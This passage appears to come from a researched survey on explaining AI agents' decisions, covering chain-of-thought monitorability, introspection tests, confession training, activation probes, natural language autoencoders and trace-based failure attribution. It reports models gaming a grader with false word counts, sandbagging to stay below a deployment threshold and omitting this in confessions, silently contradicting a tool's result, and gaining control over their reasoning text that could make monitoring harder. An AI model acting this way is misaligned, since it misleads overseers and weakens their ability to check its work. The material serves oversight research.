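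The same study looked at how well models can follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as to avoid a certain word. A model that can control this text could also make it less revealing. This had seemed a distant problem in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The leading models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

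That reassurance has weakened. In March, one small model became less than a tenth as good at following these instructions over the course of reinforcement learning, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can also make models better at it, as can training on text that other models wrote. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has far more control than other models, which nobody noticed at its release because the test did not yet exist.

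Some models can solve a problem without writing out the steps, and some can avoid a word on request. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how readable a chain of thought is, because a model may still write out steps it could skip and may never avoid a word unless asked. But the company concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure how well such monitoring works and publish the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to report such measurements to the European AI Office. Users will not usually see these reports, which would not tell them whether a particular chain of thought is complete.

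### When having to give reasons changes the decision

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested whether asking an agent for its reasons does more than make a decision visible. The agent was an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak only when it can contribute something, such as a correction or a missing fact. Khan and colleagues' SpotMe makes a similar choice.

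They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can run with or without a chain of thought. They also trained a version of it to make the decision directly, then ran that version both ways too. The test set had 400 moments from synthetic conversations. The rates that Mendi and Bent report correspond to these numbers:

| Version of the model | Spoke when it should have stayed silent (of 362) | Stayed silent when it should have spoken (of 38) |
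|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 358 | 1 |
| Original, with reasoning | 84 | 22 |
| Trained to decide directly, without reasoning | 100 | 3 |
| Trained to decide directly, with reasoning | 226 | 9 |

The original model interrupted almost every time unless it reasoned in writing. Written reasoning made it selective, but it then missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. Training it to decide without written reasoning produced the best decisions, but the model gave no reasons for them. When Mendi and Bent then turned on the trained model's written reasoning, it interrupted more than twice as often and missed more opportunities to speak.

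A company whose model classifies well without writing out its reasoning therefore cannot find out why the model acts by turning on the chain of thought. Doing so would produce a different and worse classifier. The text might faithfully explain that classifier's decisions, but these would often differ from the decisions the user was asking about.

Larger models had the same problem. A version of Qwen3 with about four times as many parameters also did best when trained to decide directly, and did worse when it had to reason. GPT-5.1 without special training interrupted needlessly 47% of the time when it answered directly and 73% of the time when Mendi and Bent asked it to reason first. The difference was small for GPT-4o.

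Mendi and Bent also examined whether the original model's written reasoning contributed to its decisions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from the numbers inside the model. They measured how often the probe ranked a moment when the model spoke above one when it stayed silent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 they got from the conversation's text alone. After the reasoning, it scored 0.98, so the decision seems to have formed while the model was writing. In the version trained to decide directly, the probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

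A probe shows when a decision becomes detectable, but not what caused it. To test whether the written reasoning affected decisions, the researchers also cut it off partway. This changed many of the decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The changes are therefore weak evidence that the model relied heavily on what it had written. Much of the effect came from disturbing the format, which pushed the model back towards interrupting all the time. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the originals, so the content mattered, but only modestly.

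So in the simple test with 600 and 650, tampering with the text may itself change the answer, and only a control such as the filler can show how much of the change it causes.

The control also helps explain why training for faithfulness failed. Mendi and Bent gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct decision, plus a bonus of 0.3 if it decided differently after finishing its reasoning than when the reasoning was cut short. The bonus was meant to encourage decisions that depended on the reasons. It made no measurable difference, perhaps because the model could earn it with decisions that depended on the presence of text, regardless of content. After training, the stated reasons matched the correct ones more often (47% of the time, up from 38%), but this doesn't show that the model acted on the reasons it stated.

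The study tests one narrow task using invented conversations, with only 38 moments that called for speaking, and its detailed tests cover a single small model. Models do better on many other tasks, such as long calculations, when they write out their reasoning, so developers don't face this choice there. The choice arises when an agent can decide well without writing, which will be true of more decisions as models improve.

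### What users see in place of the raw text

Users of the major commercial assistants often see a summary, possibly written by another model, instead of the chain of thought itself. OpenAI introduced this practice with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company gave user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw text. Long chains of thought are tedious to read, and a rival could use them to train its own model.

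OpenAI also wanted to keep the raw text useful for monitoring, which meant not training it to follow the company's content policies. The company did not want to show users text that might break those policies. Korbak and colleagues describe the same tension and make no recommendation on whether users should see the raw text. Users who could read it could report problems, but companies would come under legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe, and training it to look safe could make it less truthful. Google's accident suggests that this concern is realistic.

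Other providers have adopted summaries too. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, it said a smaller model would summarize long chains of thought. It said this was necessary only about 5% of the time, because most were short enough to show in full.

A summary can leave out a reason even when the raw text includes it. Suppose the ticket assistant's raw text mentions the residency assumption in 60% of the runs where it matters, and the summariser keeps it in 70% of those. The teacher will then see it in only 42% of the runs where it matters. The summariser may drop "using the $12 price" as a minor detail beside the steps of a purchase. It can also introduce a false cause by turning a hesitant passage about several options into one clear reason.

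A provider could extend the hint test to check whether summaries match the raw reasoning. It would plant a hint, select the runs where the raw text mentions it, and count how many of the summaries mention it too. It could also alter the reason given in the raw text and check whether the summary changes accordingly. OpenAI's safety documentation for o1 described training the summariser to keep out disallowed content. A hint test would instead measure whether summaries include the reasoning users should see.

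People outside the company cannot run this test on a product that hides the raw text, but they can use their own summariser to run it on open models such as Qwen3-8B, whose chain of thought anyone can read. The result would show how easily summaries lose a stated reason, though a commercial provider's summariser might do better or worse.

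## What models can report about themselves, and what their internals show

As language models write down less of their reasoning, people need other ways to learn why an agent acted as it did. They can ask the model afterwards or read its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Both methods can produce fluent but false statements, so researchers have had to find ways to check them.

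### Planting a thought and asking about it

To check an agent's answer to "why did you choose that price?", someone has to know the true cause. The hint test plants a cause in the prompt, but a model can read the prompt, so it could mention the hint without any access to its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the cause inside the network instead:

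1. The researcher asks the model "Tell me about dust" and records its activations just before it answers.
2. The researcher subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. This leaves a vector, a list of numbers that represents dust.
3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether the model detects one. Meanwhile, the researcher adds the vector to the activations.
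4. The trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought and names the right concept before it has written anything that would give the concept away.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Sometimes it denied detecting anything even though the injected concept appeared in its answer, as when it added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Successful answers also contained unverifiable details, such as the thought feeling "overly intense", which Lindsey warns the model may have made up.

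In another experiment, closer to what a user might ask an agent, Lindsey asked the model whether it had meant to write a particular word. When Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, the model said it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The model was still wrong to claim the intention as its own, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the vector.

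### What the reports respond to

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength, again with no false alarms. If half the trials contained an injection, about 47% of the model's denials would be false. The researchers then removed the pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, which suggests that models learn to deny having internal states even when they could report them. The modified model detected an injection and named the right concept in only 24.1% of trials. The study found that detecting and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms.

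*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) argues that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions even the claim that they can detect it. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart.

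Other evidence suggests that models can detect more than a general sense of oddness. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected a concept into a model during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before the second, so the transcript was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about which concept had been injected. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed. One model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

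Users need an agent to do something harder than any of these tests requires. The teacher with the aquarium tickets would want it to report an ordinary cause of its choice, such as the order of prices on a page, that nobody had injected and that would not be unusual for the model.

### The part of a model that it can report

A model may be unable to report some of its processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. They replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", and Claude answered "rugby".

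The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, split the model's representation of each concept into the part that the lens picks up and the rest. The first part accounted for about 6% to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

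Anthropic also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of its processing that the lens reads. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It was using the passage's actual language without drawing on the part of its processing that it could report.

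An agent's defaults may work in the same way. If the ticket assistant compared two prices, it might be able to report the comparison. But if it copied the first price as routinely as Claude continued the Spanish, it may have no reason it can report, and any reason it gives the teacher would be a guess. Nobody has yet tested this on agents' defaults, but it would explain why asking an agent for its reasons works worst for the choices a user is least likely to foresee.

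### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own lapses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when asked, writes a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model grades the confession only for honesty, and this grade does not affect the reward for the answer. A model can therefore be rewarded both for an answer that cheats and for admitting that it cheated.

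In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, a trick that could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for the confession, because pointing to a trick takes less work than inventing a convincing denial. They tested this by using the same weak grader for answers and confessions. During training, the grader became worse at catching cheating in the answers, while the confessions became more accurate. The argument is weaker when a false claim that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the answer itself.

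Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those where it broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

Almost all the misses occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not registered a mistake. Barak and colleagues later found that training made the model more likely to admit a lapse instead of reporting that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt stated that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. In most of the faulty confessions on this test, the model admitted to wrong answers but left out that it had given them to stay below the limit.

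Confessions also often revealed less about the influence of a hint or bias than a chain of thought did. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly about what it is asked to report but not about what nobody thought to ask about.

The list of judgement calls is still a promising place for an agent to disclose its assumptions. The ticket assistant could write there that it had assumed the children were residents. The developer would have to request the report before the purchase instead of after it, and the assistant would have to recognize that it had made an assumption. If it didn't recognize this, the report could easily omit the assumption, since confessions tend to miss cases where the model is confused.

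### Predicting an action from activations

Reading a model's activations does not depend on what the model reports, and it can reveal causes of its behavior that leave no trace in the text. The Decoder describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers strengthened a pattern associated with desperation. The model cheated more often on its task, but its written reasoning sometimes still looked calm and methodical.

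The simplest tool is a probe, the type of classifier that Mendi and Bent used to find out when a decision had formed. Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether an agent is about to call a tool, such as a search engine. They record the activations at many past decisions, label each by whether a call followed, and fit a weight to every number. For new activations h, the probe calculates:

P(tool call) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

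Here w is the list of weights, w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If h = (0.2, 1.5, −0.4), w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −2, the sum is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.6, which gives a probability of 83%. The display could then show "the agent will probably search the web next".

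*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that probes could predict a reasoning model's tool calls before it had written any reasoning. Researchers test whether the pattern behind such a prediction contributes to the decision by adding it to the model's activations or removing it, then checking whether the decision changes. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that such interventions can flip a model's choice about whether to call a tool.

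*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used interventions of this kind to trace how models make the decision, and found a pattern that holds across tools, subjects and phrasings. The long prompt of standing instructions that turns the model into an agent creates a tendency to call a tool, and the content of the user's request can suppress it. If an assistant searched the web to answer a simple question, the explanation might be that it searches by default and nothing in the question overrode that. This explanation is better than most self-reports would be, because it identifies the default as a cause.

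Agents take many steps, so some researchers apply probes throughout a run. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) probes a model's internal state just before each action to look for missed and unnecessary tool calls. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains probes to classify whether the activations at each step resemble those of a successful or a failing run. Either method could warn a user in time to intervene. But developers must choose what each probe is trained to detect, so they would have to foresee a problem such as assumptions about residency before building a probe for it.

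### Turning activations into sentences

A language model can learn to describe activations in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The trained model revealed both the word and the aim of the game.

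An oracle needs a question. A natural language autoencoder does not, which makes it more useful to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction ĥ of the original h:

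score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the average of the activations, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but both copies are first trained on summaries of text so that they start with sensible English.

### The agent that ignored its tool

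Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to explain a choice an agent made over several steps. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The agent called the tool, then reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492, despite instructions to report results accurately.

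The execution trace shows this mismatch but not its cause. The agent might have misread the result or planned to deceive the user. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that figure. References to deception appeared only where the model wrote the final number, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

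The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, a separate method that estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, that feature outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. Someone who had read only the answer would have assumed that the tool produced it. This is a good example of a process explanation, but it's a single case with an easy sum, and the researchers already knew the right answer.

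A more direct test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations, and Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to change a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

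### How far to believe the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were more often right about broad themes than about specifics, and that claims were more often right when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They could measure this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning may be less reliable.

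A true description may also add nothing to the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the transcript could. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so both make the same predictions, and a sensible description may reflect those predictions instead of what the activations contain. In the arithmetic case, a language model could have guessed from the transcript alone that the agent had worked out 491 by itself, so the attribution graph is stronger evidence for that explanation than the description is.

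The tools can still find things that other methods miss. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), automated auditors looked for the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. They found it 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues could tell, before a model produced any text, what it had been fine-tuned to do, although the best existing methods were better at detecting one type of misalignment.

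Most of those audits still failed, and an autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every set of activations it describes. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial agents don't have. For now, these are tools for developers and auditors, who would have to tell users what they learn.

### Explaining through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim et al., 2025) argues for agentic interpretability, in which a model actively helps a person understand it better over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and may have misunderstood, and uses this to decide what to explain next.

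This could help with two problems that earlier methods left open. Model reconciliation requires an estimate of what the user believes, and conversation is a natural way to get one. Users also can't ask about assumptions they haven't noticed, but an assistant that had learned a teacher was new to booking class trips could mention residents' prices unprompted.

However, what the person learns may depend on how the conversation unfolds, so two teachers who ask about the same purchase in different orders could get different accounts of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a model asked about an earlier action can reread the whole transcript and combine clues that it had not combined when it acted. Even a good analysis of the transcript may therefore be a poor account of the decision.

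A developer could ask a model about the same run in several conversations, then compare its explanations with each other and with the execution trace. Inconsistencies would expose unreliable explanations, but consistent explanations could still be unfaithful, since a model can repeat the same plausible story. A model that tracks the user's beliefs poses another risk, because it could use them to choose the explanation the user will find most convincing.

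### Do people meet the same standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) think that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and goals, not by describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of automated decisions should take the same form, and that demands to expose a system's inner workings can set too high a standard.

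Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common ideas about what would cause such a choice. A ticket assistant that took the first price on the page and then cited the school's location would make the same kind of mistake.

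The comparison with people is a fair objection to demanding a complete and faithful account of every choice. But there are grounds for relying on people's reasons that don't apply to a model's. Listeners share much of the speaker's psychology, so they have some idea when a tired or hurried person is likely to overlook something. People are also accountable for what they tell others. A travel agent who claims to have checked the residency rules can lose customers if the claim is false, and a client can expect the agent to check them next time. A language model can give the same reason without risking such a loss, and it can act differently on the next run.

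This reply has limits too. Shared psychology did not make the passers-by right about why they chose the stockings, and it may have made their false reasons more believable. Accountability motivates people to be honest, but they still can't report causes they never noticed. A company could also accept some accountability for its agent, for instance by refunding the teacher's surcharge.

We can reasonably ask more of AI agents than of people in one respect, because AI agents are much easier to test. Nobody can return a human travel agent to the moment of a decision and change one detail, but a developer can rerun the ticket assistant many times with the two prices in the opposite order. If it then usually picks the non-residents' price, the location of the school was not the reason for its choice.

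## Turning the record of an agent's actions into an explanation

An execution trace is easier to get than a model's activations, because the software that runs an agent can store each step as it happens, whichever model the agent uses. A common format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a run into spans, each covering one unit of activity, such as a model call or a tool call. Spans can be nested, so a web search can appear under the sub-agent that requested it.

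A trace is stronger evidence than an agent's stated reasons because the software records each tool call as it runs, and the model cannot change that record by describing the call differently later. Traces usually also include text the model wrote, such as a plan. A trace is good evidence that the model wrote this text, but not that the text is true. Even a complete trace shows only what the agent did, such as reporting 491 after its tool returned 492, and not why.

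Few users could read a raw trace. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of traces for testing error detection. Its traces of research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens, longer than most novels, and the longest had 7.5 million.

### Comparing what an agent did with the evidence it had

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, by Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, describes a way to turn a trace into an explanation for users. Suppose that somebody asks an agent when a museum opened and what an adult ticket costs. The method then works like this:

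1. A program converts the trace into a standard list of steps and marks each item as a question from the user, a tool input, a tool output, a reflection by the agent, an error or the final answer.
2. A language model splits the request into requirements that can be checked separately. Here they are the opening year and the adult price.
3. For each step, the model proposes whether the agent acts as if each requirement is met, judging by what it does next. It also proposes whether the trace contains evidence that meets the requirement. Evidence is internal if the agent wrote it and external if it came from a tool. Each proposal has to cite a place in the trace.
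4. Ordinary code throws out proposals whose citation does not exist or is of the wrong type. An optional check tests whether the cited text really supports the requirement.
5. The code combines the three yes-or-no values for each requirement into one of eight labels.
6. A language model writes a narrative from the finished report and may not add anything to it.

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
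|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour fits the evidence in the first four rows but not in the last four. If the agent finds a page that gives the opening year but no prices, and then answers "1972, and €14", the price is ungrounded. The agent may have remembered it correctly from training or made it up. The label means only that nothing in the record supports the price, so the user has good reason to check it.

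Now suppose the page did give the price, near the bottom, but the agent then searches for the price again. This is missed external evidence. The mistake may only waste time, but it could also lead the agent to replace a correct price with an outdated one from another site.

"Self grounded" claims deserve more suspicion than their place in the table suggests. If the agent writes "adult tickets cost €14" in a note to itself without looking it up, that note counts as internal evidence. A false claim can therefore move from "ungrounded" to "self grounded" just because the agent wrote it down before answering. Vineis and colleagues keep the two kinds of evidence separate so that a reader can see when the agent is the only source, but they do not try to judge whether the agent's answer is correct.

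### How accurate the reports were

The evaluation used 548 traces of agents answering questions using tools such as web search and a calculator. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, did all the language work. For comparison, the same model filled in the whole report directly, given the same requirements and form.

For 32 of the traces, from 12 questions, a human annotator built a reference report from the original record. Each entry in the reference covers one requirement at one step, and a generated report's score is the share of these entries it got right. For example, three requirements and ten steps make 30 entries, so a report with 24 correct entries scores 0.80. Reports from the full method averaged 0.816, and reports the model wrote directly averaged 0.061.

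The gap is very large, but the scoring was strict: a single wrong status, label or citation made the whole entry wrong. The direct reports' score of 0.061 therefore does not mean that 94% of their content was false. A small model that fills in a long form in one go will make many such errors, and a larger model might do much better. The full method did worse on eight traces from TRAIL, which mainly contain the agent's reasoning and have no explicit calls to outside tools. It averaged 0.644 on these, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 for the two agents that the researchers built.

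The narratives are the part most users would read. People judged 73% of the 26 narratives that the model wrote directly from the trace to be complete, but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the trace. They rejected none of the 32 from the full method. A direct summary can therefore seem complete while misdescribing the run. When the model filled in the form itself and the narrative was based on that form, people found 90% of the narratives faithful to the form but only 48% complete. So a narrative can match the form and still explain the run poorly if the form is poor.

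Twelve questions are a small sample, and automated judging can't safely make up for it. Of the 23 direct narratives that both people and a language model rated, people approved of 22% overall and the model approved of 83%.

Vineis and colleagues did not test requests that leave an important choice open, but judging by how their method works, it would probably have missed the mistake with the aquarium tickets. In their experiments the requirements came only from the request, and the teacher's request did not mention residency. The price the agent used was on the aquarium's page, so the report would have labelled it "externally grounded" and raised no flag. The method can also add requirements during a run, but to catch this mistake the model would have had to add one about where the children live after finding two prices on the page.

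### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, people usually want to know where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the agents acted correctly from then on. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

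The best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, they almost never found the step. Identifying the agent is easier partly because there are only a few to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a later test in which GPT-4o identified the right agent in about 60% of one set of Who&When cases and the right step in 7%. It concludes that such a judge "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason".

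Deshpande and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model has to locate the span where each of 841 errors in 148 traces occurred and classify the error. The first models tested did very badly, and newer ones did no better when they read the whole trace at once. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had GPT-5.4 check each span separately and added some checks on the whole run.

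| Method | Right place and type, research tasks | Right place and type, software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span with checks on the whole run (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

Madvil and colleagues define the score as the share of reported errors that are real. It does not count the real errors that a method missed, so a method that reports only obvious errors could score well. Still, the same model did far better when it had less to read at a time.

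One of their examples shows why the checks on the whole run are also necessary. An agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video but invented them instead. The span-by-span check caught the invention and a badly formed tool call. It missed that the agent had never retrieved anything relevant and had kept repeating failed calls, because neither problem is visible in a single span.

Other researchers have also improved results by narrowing what the model has to consider. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first reduces the trace to a set of candidate steps, and its best combination of methods identifies the responsible step 50.0% of the time. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to a language model and trains a separate network to pick out the responsible step from the model's activations. This beat the strongest earlier method on the two parts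 of Who&When by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points. *ASCon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 63.9% for the step and 81.6% for the agent on its own test data.

Better models probably account for some of the progress since 2025. *BLADE* (2026) finds the right step 57.6% of the time on average, but simply giving a model the whole trace achieved 52.0% on the same cases. Those cases include errors planted by researchers, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 14.2% from Who&When.

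Some high scores may reflect how people labelled the data. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents whose success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each run to find the decisive step, which they defined as the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped early, often by handing the customer over to a person, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped.

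On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the trace. On the failures that replay could verify, it did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the score of the best such rule from a method's own score. If a method is right 80% of the time and the rule 78%, reading the trace has added only two points. By this measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage over the rule on other data.

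The choice of definition also affects what a user learns. Who&When's definition places the error in the aquarium purchase at the step where the agent noted the residents' price. Replay would place it at the purchase itself, because the agent could still have bought the right tickets until then. A teacher needs to know about the noted price to correct the agent, and about the purchase step to stop it in time.

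All this applies only when somebody knows the run has failed, and an agent that gives up may leave no error message. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model whether each run had succeeded, it labeled 99% of them failures. About 90% had failed, so most of the labels were correct, but they were useless for telling failed runs from successful ones. A score based on comparing the agent's activations with those from successful runs worked better. It was higher for a failed run than for a successful one about 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using such a score to decide which runs people should review first.

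### Paths not taken in a long run

Many runs deserve an explanation even though they have not obviously failed. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents for research, in runs lasting from minutes to more than 19 hours. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another had seen an agent drop promising hypotheses without giving a reason.

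Atlas is a workspace for reviewing such runs after they finish. It displays each run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node for each turn the agent took. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with a reason. Clicking on a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal, and which papers, hypotheses or experiments it used or produced. A researcher who doubts a finding can also follow links back to the experiment behind it, open the code, and see, for instance, that the agent counted only exact matches as correct.

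Users of Atlas can arrange the same items in six ways, including a timeline, a table and a graph of which experiment tested which hypothesis. This matters when a run produces a lot of material. In a study with 14 researchers, the average run took 84 minutes and produced 170 items, most of them papers the agent had found. Participants thought they could see the agent's decisions much better with Atlas than with a chat window and file viewer that gave access to the same record. The study did not test whether they understood the runs correctly.

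In a longer trial with six of them, one participant concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully. The tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A user who read only the summary could have based further work on a result that didn't mean what they thought.

However, the tree mixes evidence of different quality. The code and results of an experiment are records of what happened. The reasons for ruling out a direction are text that the agent wrote about itself, with all the problems of written reasoning. In some phases, the prompts in the paper's appendix instruct the agent to list two or three deferred options unless there was only one plausible path. An agent can comply by inventing alternatives that it never considered. Some links between a step and its sources also depend on a line where the agent must name the items it focused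 on.

Writing reasons down at the time, as Langley and colleagues recommended, at least prevents the agent from fitting its explanation to the outcome. But the deferred branches are best read as ideas worth trying, which is how eight of the 14 participants used them.

### What to record when an agent has memory or helpers

An explanation based on a trace can cover only what the software has stored. Zhu and colleagues note that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of messages between agents. They also describe how an early error can stay hidden. A misreading at one step may limit the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step.

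Memory can stretch that delay to months. Suppose that in March a user tells a travel assistant to avoid flights before 9 a.m. because they take their child to school, and the assistant saves "no flights before 9". In August, when there is no school, the assistant leaves out a cheap flight at 7 a.m. The trace of the August run shows a search with a time limit but doesn't explain the limit. The software can explain it only if it recorded when the assistant saved the note, which message the note came from, and that the assistant retrieved the note for this search. The log should also keep the user's original wording, since the saved note leaves out the reason.

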